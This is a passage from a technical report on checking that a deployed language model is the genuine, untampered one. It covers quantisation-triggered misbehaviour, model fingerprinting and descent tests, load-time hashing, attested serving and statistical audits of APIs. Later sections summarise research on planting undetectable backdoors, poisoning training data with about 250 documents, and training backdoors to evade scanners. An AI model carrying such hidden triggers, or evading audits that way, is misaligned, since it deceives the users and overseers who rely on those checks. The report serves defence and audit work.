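The team mainly needs a computer with enough memory. According to the llama.cpp guide that Debian distributes, the software loads the whole model, so the team needs about 140 gigabytes of memory as well as the disk space. The guide lists a finished Q4_K_M copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 43.1 gigabytes. That is nearly five bits per weight rather than four, because the file also contains scales and stores some tensors more precisely. Keeping the original, the 16-bit GGUF and the finished copy on disk takes about 325 gigabytes.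 If the team wants to use calibration, it also has to run the full model on sample text.

In return, the team does not have to trust a third party's conversion or reproduce anyone else's file byte for byte. It still has to trust llama.cpp, and should get it from its real publisher too. It can then sign the finished copy so that its own servers can verify it.

The second choice is to insist on a copy that comes with a full manifest. The converter has to publish the source and calibration files, and somebody has to repeat the conversion. A team that does this alone does as much work as it would to make its own copy, so it gains little unless it particularly wants the converter's recipe. Re-derivation makes more sense when the work is shared. Liu and Tsai propose that independent checkers post signed results to a transparency log, so that thousands of users could rely on a few rebuilds. Publishers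 now record so little that a team that insists on a full manifest will have very few copies to choose from.

Finally, the team can accept a copy converted by someone it trusts, ideally the original developer, which takes almost no effort. IBM's *gguf*, a public code repository, contains the automated process that converts the company's Granite models. The process accepts only models from IBM's official account, lists llama.cpp versions known to work for many of them, and requires every converted model to run successfully before release. Outsiders can read how the process works, but they still have to trust that IBM used it to produce the published files. If the developer hasn't published a converted copy and the team uses a volunteer's, the volunteer's reputation is nearly all the evidence it has.

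Whichever method the team chooses, it should test the copy on some of its own tasks before relying on it, since a faithful copy can still be useless. *Broken on Arrival* tested 327 GGUF files meant to be able to write code and found seven in Ollama's official library that did not work. It rebuilt five of the seven and found that none was corrupted. An earlier version of the study had attributed the failures to the conversions because it compared them with copies made using a different recipe.

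### Harm that appears only after quantisation

Someone who controls the original weights can prepare them so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly once an honest person quantises it. Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* (2025) with three language models and nine GGUF formats. The bad behaviour included insecure code, planted content and refusals of harmless requests.

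Re-derivation cannot catch this attack, because the conversion is faithful and a checker who repeats it gets the same harmful copy. Quantising the model oneself does not help either. It is less clear how easily an attacker could do this in practice. Liu and Tsai tried the published code on a small model in a preliminary run and did not get a working attack, though one failed attempt is weak evidence.

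This is mainly a danger with weights from an unknown fine-tuner, since a reputable developer has little reason to sabotage its own model. The obvious precaution is to run safety tests on the quantised copy as well as the original. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing their behaviour, but adds that nobody has yet validated a detector that works this way. Testers do not have to guess a secret phrase to set off these attacks. *ReQOR* (2026) explains that quantisation itself is the trigger, so the harm may show up in ordinary use. The tests should therefore include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones that the original refuses.

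### Fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model has had further training, for example on medical texts. This training changes the weights, so the model's digests will not match the base model's. Repeating the training to check the result would require all the data and settings, and even then rounding differences could prevent an exact match.

Some fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that the user applies to the base model. This is easier to check because the team can verify the base exactly and only the adapter is new. But an adapter that behaves well with the full-precision base can misbehave with a quantised base. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) therefore tests the adapter with both the original base and the exact quantised copy that will run.

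If the fine-tuner has published a complete set of new weights, the team can at least test whether they descend from the base model named on the page. The simplest test measures how similar the two sets of weights are. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), this test separated related from unrelated models perfectly in ordinary cases, but it is easy to defeat. Each layer contains thousands of units, which can be reordered without changing the model's output if the weights connected to them are rearranged to match. When the researchers shuffled and rescaled the units, the similarity scores fell by 97%, although the models still gave the same outputs.

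Changing the number of layers can also make a direct comparison fail. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers started from the weights of Mistral-7B and extended the model from 32 layers to 48.

### Independence tests

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of units to detect whether one model descends from another. Two models count as independent if their training began from separate sets of random numbers. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit should pair with the one in the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing should be random. With only ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in about 3.6 million cases, and real layers have thousands of units.

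The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between independent models. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Users set the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 1% should produce one or two false alarms on average among the 141 independent pairs, but a threshold of one in a billion would still detect every related pair.

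The test also worked on larger models, confirming that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Despite its name, Llama 3.1 70B tested as independent of Llama 2, with a p-value of 0.571.

Shuffling the units after fine-tuning defeats this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that uses two sets of weights in each layer. If one set is shuffled, the other has to be shuffled in the same way, or the model's outputs change. The test pairs up the two models' units using each set separately, then checks whether the two pairings agree. It still detected related models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

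The second test does not give exact p-values. Its scores for the 141 independent pairs were distributed as p-values should be, but this is not guaranteed for other pairs. The researchers also could not try every way of disguising a copy, so a new one might defeat the test.

### Fingerprints from a model's answers

Some tests need only a model's answers, so they can be used when a company offers a model online without releasing the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models. Of the pairs their test called related, 90–95% were. It found only 80–90% of the related pairs, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is independent. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the rates may differ for one with 70 billion.

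Carefully chosen prompts may do better. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make a base model and its descendants respond in the same distinctive way. They report a false-alarm rate near zero on five base models and about 700 variants, including quantised ones.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give unusual answers to secret prompts. The checker tries several of these prompts and declares a match if enough answers are right. Suppose an unrelated model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer, and the guesses are independent. If the checker requires at least five right answers out of ten, the chance of a false match is about 0.16%. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the chance of guessing each answer was usually well below 10%. It also warns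 that whoever runs the model can change how the model picks its words, which may hide the fingerprint or produce false matches. The team can use this method only if the developer planted a fingerprint and is willing to check it or share the prompts.

### What descent leaves open

Zhu and colleagues' tests can show that two models are related, but cannot tell whether one came from the other or both came from a third. If two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, for example, the tests will report that their models are related. A method called MoTHer tries to use patterns in the weights to infer which model came first, according to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025).

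The tests also treat a distilled model as independent of the model whose answers it was trained to imitate, because its weights started from different random numbers. This would matter to a company enforcing a licence, but less to the team, which wants to know whose weights it is running.

Even a correct positive result shows only which base model the weights came from. The fine-tuner could still have added a backdoor or removed safety training. The team should therefore treat the fine-tuner as the publisher, look for a signature or digest from them, and decide whether it trusts them as much as it trusts the base model's developer.

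## Checking that the running model is the verified one

The team has now checked and signed a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. The signature covers the stored files, but users interact with a program that loaded some copy of those files, perhaps months after the signing.

Suppose the team serves the 140-gigabyte release from several machines with Kubernetes, software that starts programs across a group of servers and restarts them when they fail. The serving program comes in a container image, a package with everything the program needs to run. When a new server starts, it normally downloads the model from the company's storage to a local disk and then loads it into GPU memory. The wrong model can get in at each stage:

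| Place | How the model could change | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Someone replaces a file, or points the label "production" at another version | Comparing digests at every download |
| Container image | Someone rebuilds it under the same label with a different template or loading code | Requesting the image by digest, not by label |
| Cache on a server | An old or altered copy remains under the right name | Finding cached copies by digest and rehashing them |
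| Local disk | Another program edits a file after the check | Read-only access, and a check at loading |
| GPU memory | Someone who controls the machine alters the weights on the way there, or afterwards | Hashing on the GPU, and hardware isolation |

Serving programs often have start-up settings that let the operator supply a different chat template or add an adapter. Either one changes the model's behaviour without altering any verified file, so the team should review and sign these settings too.

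### The gap between checking and use

If a script verifies the model at 9:00 and the server loads it at 9:10, anyone who can write to the disk has ten minutes to swap the files. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

In Kubernetes, days can pass between checking a model and loading it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that the download step runs when Kubernetes creates a pod, a group of containers that run together and can share a folder. If only the serving program crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without repeating the download step or any check attached to that step. A model that passed its check on Monday may load again on Friday from a folder that other containers could have changed. Giving the serving program read-only access doesn't prevent those containers, or an administrator who can run commands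 inside the pod, from changing the files.

The surest way to close the gap between checking a file and loading it is to read the file once, hash those bytes in memory and load the same bytes. The sample loader in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* instead reads a file to hash it and then opens the same path again to load the model, so a swap between the two reads would go unnoticed. Some loaders map a file into memory instead of copying it, and the operating system may then fetch parts of it from the disk again after the check.

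### What a check at load time costs

Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, has proposed that KServe verify digests and signatures when it downloads a model. The proposal was still under review when the study came out. In its strict mode, the server doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. An attacker who controls the storage could stop new servers from starting, but could not make them run an altered model. A second mode issues a warning and starts the model anyway, which is useful during a changeover but gives no protection.

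To find out what hashing would cost, Kliukovkin used a rented machine with 32 gigabytes of memory and a disk rated at 125 mebibytes a second. The test files were mostly random data, the same size as real models, and came from storage on the same machine. These are the median times:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
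| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. A separate pass has to read everything again. The smaller model fitted in memory, so its second read was quick, but the larger one had to be read from the disk again. At the disk's rated speed, that takes about 18 of the 20 minutes that the separate pass added. A faster disk would shorten the pass. These times don't include checking a signature, but the time for that doesn't grow with the size of the model.

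A hash computed during the download covers the data as it arrives. It doesn't detect later changes to the copy on disk, so a server that frequently restarts still needs to check the file when it loads the model.

The team could instead package the model as a container image. Kubernetes can then check the image's signature before starting anything, because the request can specify the exact image by its digest. When a server downloads loose files from a storage bucket or a hub, a check at that stage can use only their address, and the files may change before the download. Kliukovkin notes that current checking tools need extra configuration to find model images.

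Packaging also makes later starts much faster. On a machine that already had the 140-gigabyte image, a new server was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes for downloading the loose files again. The first start was slower, at 76 minutes compared with 39 for the loose files. But later starts reuse the cached image, and container software normally checks digests only when it fetches an image. Someone with full control of the machine could still alter the cached copy after that check.

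### Hashing on the GPU

In an ordinary check, the CPU hashes the weights before they are sent to the GPU. Someone with access to the connection between the two, or to the GPU's memory, could change the weights after the check. Two papers from 2025 propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, with ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. They reported a 269-fold speed-up for the hash function SHA-3. But for SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, Sentry was only between 1.1 and 30 times as fast, depending on the model and the version of the method. The fastest version generally needed little extra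 memory, at most 54 megabytes for a model of 8.6 gigabytes.

That model had only 1.6 billion parameters, so the team cannot assume the same speed-up for a model with 70 billion, especially with the weights spread over several cards. The team also could not use the developer's manifest as a reference, because Sentry's tree produces a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so somebody would have to sign a digest made in Sentry's way. The tokenizer and chat template need a separate check, since they normally stay off the GPU. Sentry also assumes that nobody has compromised the machine that runs the check.

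*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*, from Intel Labs, describes a similar system designed mainly for Intel's GPUs. The paper claims that the system cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but it supports this with hardware bandwidths and general scaling behaviour, not timings for particular models. The system does not yet provide hardware proof that the check ran properly. The paper lists this as a future feature that depends on an Intel technology for extending a CPU's protected area to the GPU. Without such proof, a compromised operating system could skip the check and report a pass.

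### Attested serving

A customer who uses the same model through a provider's API only sends and receives text, and has no model files to check. The customer has to trust the provider's claim that the model is genuine, however carefully the provider checks it.

With attested serving, the provider's hardware signs a statement of which model it loaded. It could work like this:

1. The provider publishes its serving software, so that outsiders can inspect it and calculate its digest.
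2. The software starts in a protected area of the server, and the hardware measures it.
3. The software hashes the model as it loads, and the hardware's signed report includes that digest along with a public key for the connection.
4. The customer sends a random number, checks the signed reply, and compares both digests with reference values.
5. The customer sends requests only over a connection encrypted with that key.

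The third step is necessary because the standard GPU report doesn't cover the model. Without the last step, a provider could show a report from a machine running the verified model and answer requests from another machine. The customer also relies on whoever inspected the software to confirm that it runs the same weights it hashes. The key-extraction attacks of 2025 are a serious problem because the provider has physical access to the server and a financial reason to cheat.

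Attested serving compares digests, so differences in how machines round numbers don't affect it. It can also help with a closed model if the developer publishes a digest but keeps the weights secret. A customer could then confirm, for example, that the provider is running the files an auditor tested, without learning anything else about them.

KServe can already decrypt an encrypted model inside a protected area, but Kliukovkin points out that this only controls who can read the model and doesn't check that it is the right one.

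### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If the provider doesn't offer attestation, the customer can check the model only through its answers. The customer has to compare many answers statistically, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, two machines running the same model can give different answers, because a tiny rounding difference may decide between two almost equally likely words, changing the rest of the answer.

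*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy. The test counts how many characters or word pieces match, position by position, in each pair of answers. If answers from the same source match each other noticeably better than they match answers from the other source, the two models probably differ. With 250 answers (ten to each of 25 prompts), the test detected known alterations, such as quantisation, at a median rate of 77.4%. Swaps between unrelated models were easier to detect than swaps within Meta's Llama family. The test detected a switch between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

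"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, each one a particular Llama model from one of nine providers. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. The eleven were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each test cost less than $1.

These results don't show that any provider swapped the model. Quantisation or an undisclosed setting could also have caused the differences, and Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's. The results are too old to describe what these companies serve now. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

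### How many requests an audit needs

A provider that replaces only some answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a test that scores each answer by how surprising its words would be if the claimed model had written them. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would explain.

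Suppose a customer pays for Qwen3.8-27B, but the provider sends some requests to the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. The study's published results for one deployment of the older model, with answers of up to 400 tokens (word pieces), give these chances of detection:

| Share of answers from the older model | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
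| 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |

A customer who wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a provider that replaces 10% of its answers should therefore send 400 requests. If the provider replaces 25%, 200 requests are enough, but if it replaces only 5%, 400 are far too few.

The sampling formula for chips would give far too low a number here, because it assumes that the laboratory recognises every fake it examines. With 10% substitution, 29 requests give a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from the older model, but most of that model's answers look plausible for the newer one. The customer needs enough of them for the unusual ones to stand out. In this case, an endpoint fails only if more than five answers in a batch of 200 are very surprising.

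The API charges for 200 requests came to less than $0.16, so 400 should cost less than $0.32. The customer also needs the claimed model's weights and a GPU to score the answers. Scoring took two to eight minutes per 200 answers. Choosing the threshold takes further work, because the customer has to generate answers from the claimed model under many settings.

The table would be misleading as a general guide because how a provider runs the substitute can matter as much as which model it is. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test always detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from another family. When the older Qwen model ran on its developer's own platform instead, the test detected it in long answers at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

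### Honest providers that fail

Mei and colleagues also tested 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check. The highest false-alarm rate for any of them was 6.9%, so a single alarm is a reason to repeat the audit but not to accuse the provider.

The rate was much higher for a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. The test flagged that provider's endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies the same weakness in tests based on text. It instead compares which tools a model chooses to call, such as a search engine or a calculator, and reports detecting a substitution in all 630 pairs of checkpoints tested. That result does not give the false-alarm rate.

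A test becomes less sensitive when it allows for a wider range of honest settings. Mei and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for the same range as their own. With 200 requests and short answers, the adapted test never detected substitution when it affected 10% of answers. Neither did the rank-based uniformity test, a 2025 method. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this method typically ranks one answer from the API against 100 from a local copy, and every rank should be equally likely if the models are the same. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing test, and Gao and colleagues designed their test mainly for endpoints where every answer comes from an altered model.

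The customer also has to decide what counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues treat quantisation as a deviation, while Mei and colleagues include some quantised versions among the settings they count as honest. Their test almost never flagged the three Qwen endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights. A customer paying for full precision would need a stricter test.

A provider can remove much of this uncertainty by sharing its seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* describes how a checker with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation and expect the same answer, apart from small numerical differences. This makes it much harder to pass off another model's output as genuine. The checker needs the provider's help and a copy of the weights, so a customer who has only the API cannot use this method.

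### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider can pass an output test by sending requests that look like tests to the real model and ordinary ones to a cheaper substitute. Gao and colleagues sent each of 25 Wikipedia fragments ten times, a pattern that would be easy to notice. Mei and colleagues instead used one answer to each of many ordinary prompts, including real conversations, code and mathematics.

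A customer could also score the answers to its own daily work. The provider could then pass only by using the right model for that work, or by using a substitute so rarely that the test misses it. The customer should choose requests at random from different times of day over several weeks, because the provider might use the substitute only when its servers are busy.

### Closed models

Scoring answers under the claimed model requires its weights, which the developer may not have released. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the developer's own API as the reference for customers who buy access through a reseller, or relay.

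Miao and colleagues repeatedly ask both services to make a simple choice, such as picking a number, letter or colour. Models differ in which options they pick most often. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, one model might usually answer 7 and another 4. The test compares how often each option comes up and combines the results from five questions. It sends the relay 250 requests, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. The researchers report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including closed ones, when the relay replaced every answer.

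As with the other methods, an honest relay can fail because of a changed setting, and a dishonest relay can easily recognise the repeated questions. A failed test also doesn't show whether the relay is running a different model or the same model with a hidden prompt or an added search tool.

A customer who buys directly from the developer has no separate reference. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues that tests based only on output or style are often unreliable against realistic substitutions, and proposes examining summaries of the model's reasoning instead. Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. The customer can save a few hundred answers on the first day and repeat the prompts later. This can show that the service has changed, but not whether it was running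 the advertised model on the first day.

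## What a verified checkpoint can still hide

Even if the team's 70-billion-parameter model passes every check so far, the team knows only that it is running the files the signer released. Those files would still contain any backdoor that someone planted in the weights before signing.

A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a model might write secure code until a prompt mentions a particular company, then start adding security flaws. Like a hardware Trojan, a backdoor can be inserted before the product is signed, so the signature is still valid. A data-only file format does not help, because the backdoor is in the weights. Unlike attacks that appear only after quantisation, a backdoor can also work at full precision.

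A developer, or an employee with access to the training systems, could plant a backdoor. An outsider could also slip harmful examples into the training data, and an honest developer would then sign the resulting model without knowing about the tampering.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a customer can always find a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

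They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing at telling whether a model was honestly trained or backdoored. A method is efficient if its running time grows like a fixed power of the model's size, such as the square or the cube. Trying every possible key is not efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

What Goldwasser and colleagues could prove depends on what the inspector can see:

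| | The inspector can only send inputs | The inspector also has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which is enough to build secure digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices, or about faint patterns in noisy data, are hard |
| Result | Nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the two models differ | Nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

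The backdoor construction for query access puts a digital-signature check inside the model, and only someone with the private key can produce an input that passes it. Finding a trigger by testing would therefore require forging a signature. But an inspector with the weights might notice the added check, since it is not disguised.

In the backdoor construction for weight access, the trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Without the key, these look like ordinary random numbers. For one of the two network types, the proof relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some modern encryption relies on the same family of problems, so an efficient detector would also be a breakthrough in code-breaking. The backdoor has a practical weakness because anyone who sees one altered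 input beside its original can work out the key.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning training data would probably not meet their definition, because statistical tests can detect the traces.

The networks in the weight-access result are also much simpler than a language model. Their random first layer stays fixed, whereas training a language model normally adjusts every layer many times. The paper calls this result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

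The later paper *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theorem to networks with many layers. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. With a million numbers compressed into 100, that is about 1%. The first layer must again be random and fixed. The backdoor is also narrower than one that triggers a chosen answer, because it lets the trainer find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost the same.

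Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's do, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives the key holder no advantage.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the weight-access result to some language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this extension depends on a method of scrambling programs that is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits. For ordinary trained networks, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) conjectures that in some settings no practical test would detect a backdoor.

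*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) presents a result that favours defenders when attackers can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can pick up the trigger rule from 1,000 such examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

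The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a team that has just downloaded an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko's argument is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to a trainer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents an attacker plants matters more than their percentage of the training text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would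 be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training text, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200; a rise of 50 was already enough to make the text noticeably worse.

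Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Attacking a larger model therefore took no more work, even though its developer had far more text to check.

Checking the training text by hand would be impractical. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. Someone reading them at random would have to read almost 1.9 million for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned ones. A software filter could easily find pages of gibberish, but an attacker who wanted a subtler effect would write documents that look more normal.

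The study tested a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure. Nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complex, such as inserting security flaws into code. The team's model is also more than five times the size of the largest one tested. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

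A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the behaviour was more dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on data from outside contractors faces the same risk.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In another of the study's experiments, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a range of safety-training methods Anthropic tried on backdoored models failed to remove the backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer could, in theory, rebuild any network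 so that standard further training does not change it.

### Scanning released weights

Microsoft's scanner looks for traces that ordinary poisoning tends to leave. It first prompts the model with special markers from its chat template, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the training examples that implanted the backdoor. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that this can often reveal complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

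The scanner then picks out suspicious fragments and tests how the model reacts to them. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. The scanner produces a ranked list of possible triggers, which need not include the exact phrase because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The announcement describes the false-alarm rate only as low, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which is probably closer to what a serious attacker would want.

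Triggers based on a topic can also be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. It had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether the trigger would surface. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. This tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the whole scanner. Even knowing what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out triggers based on meaning in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

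Khilar's own method looks for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base and identifies the word pieces that the changed weights react to unusually strongly, using a few clean fine-tuned models to establish what is normal. On two small models, the top-ranked word piece was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This could help a team that has downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned model, but not one that doubts the original release, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with.

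For models available only through an API, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, so that it might produce its own backdoor trigger by chance. It compared this with sending the same prompt repeatedly.

| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | None |
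| Khilar's comparison of weights | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| Feeding answers back | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts, but none on one of six models | 2 of 1,185 attempts |
| Repeating one prompt | A trigger in 0.83% of attempts, but none on the same model | 0 of 1,200 attempts |

These false-alarm rates may understate the risk of flagging a clean model. A method that wrongly flags as many as 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of six. Khilar's method also flagged two of the six before an adjustment for differences in how much training had changed each model. The rate of 2 in 1,185 is for single attempts, so 200 independent attempts on a clean model would have about a 29% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Both false alarms came from the same model, so the risk on others may be lower.

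As with pickle scanners, false alarms could easily outnumber real backdoors found if backdoors are rare. But they are manageable if the scanner reports a possible trigger phrase, because an engineer can test it on an isolated copy of the model.

An attacker who knows how a scanner works is a bigger problem. When Khilar trained backdoored models to avoid the method's measurement, the method failed on both trigger designs tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar also reports that an earlier type of weight analysis separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion. The team can still reasonably scan its 70-billion-parameter model, but a clean result would be weak evidence at that size.

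### Signed records of training

Because finished weights reveal so little, a developer can instead publish signed records of how it made them. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's digest, the process and inputs that produced the model, and the model's properties, such as a test score. A signature on any of these claims does not show that the claim is true.

An AI bill of materials is the simplest such record. It lists the datasets, base models and software that went into a model, and software standards such as SPDX and CycloneDX include formats for it. The in-toto framework can record the process in more detail. Whoever carries out a stage, such as cleaning the data, signs the digests of its input and output files. A checker can then confirm that training used the same files that cleaning produced.

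SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for the systems that produce these records. At its higher levels, the build service itself signs the record and keeps the signing key away from the people whose jobs it runs. To lie about the inputs, an employee would then have to compromise the service or get a false input accepted as real.

| Record | What it establishes | What users must take on trust | Main cost |
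|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | What the developer says it used | That the list is complete and true | Staff time to compile and update it |
| Signed stages (in-toto) | Who signed for each stage, and that the recorded files match from one stage to the next | That each stage did what its record says | Hashing at every stage, and more keys to protect |
| Record from an isolated build service (SLSA) | What the service says it ran, and on which inputs | The service, and the quality of the inputs | Moving training to such a service |
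| Proof of training | That the stated data and procedure produced these weights | That the data is harmless, and the random numbers honest unless the proof covers them | Much more computation |

Hashing the training data takes little compute compared with training. At about four bytes a token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is 60 terabytes. One processor core hashing 500 megabytes a second would need about 33 hours, and several cores can share the work.

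It is harder to show that the records belong to these particular weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that there is no efficient way to tie signed statements about training data to the resulting model. A developer could sign the digest of a clean dataset, train on that dataset plus 250 other documents, and publish the resulting model. The model's digest would not reveal the extra documents. An auditor also cannot easily repeat the training to check, because it involves random steps and hardware-specific adjustments.

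The data suppliers, the base model's developer, the fine-tuner and the company that quantised the model may each have to sign records for their own part of the work. If one of them doesn't, the chain of records has a gap, just as a chip's paperwork does when a broker will not name its supplier.

### Proving that the data produced the weights

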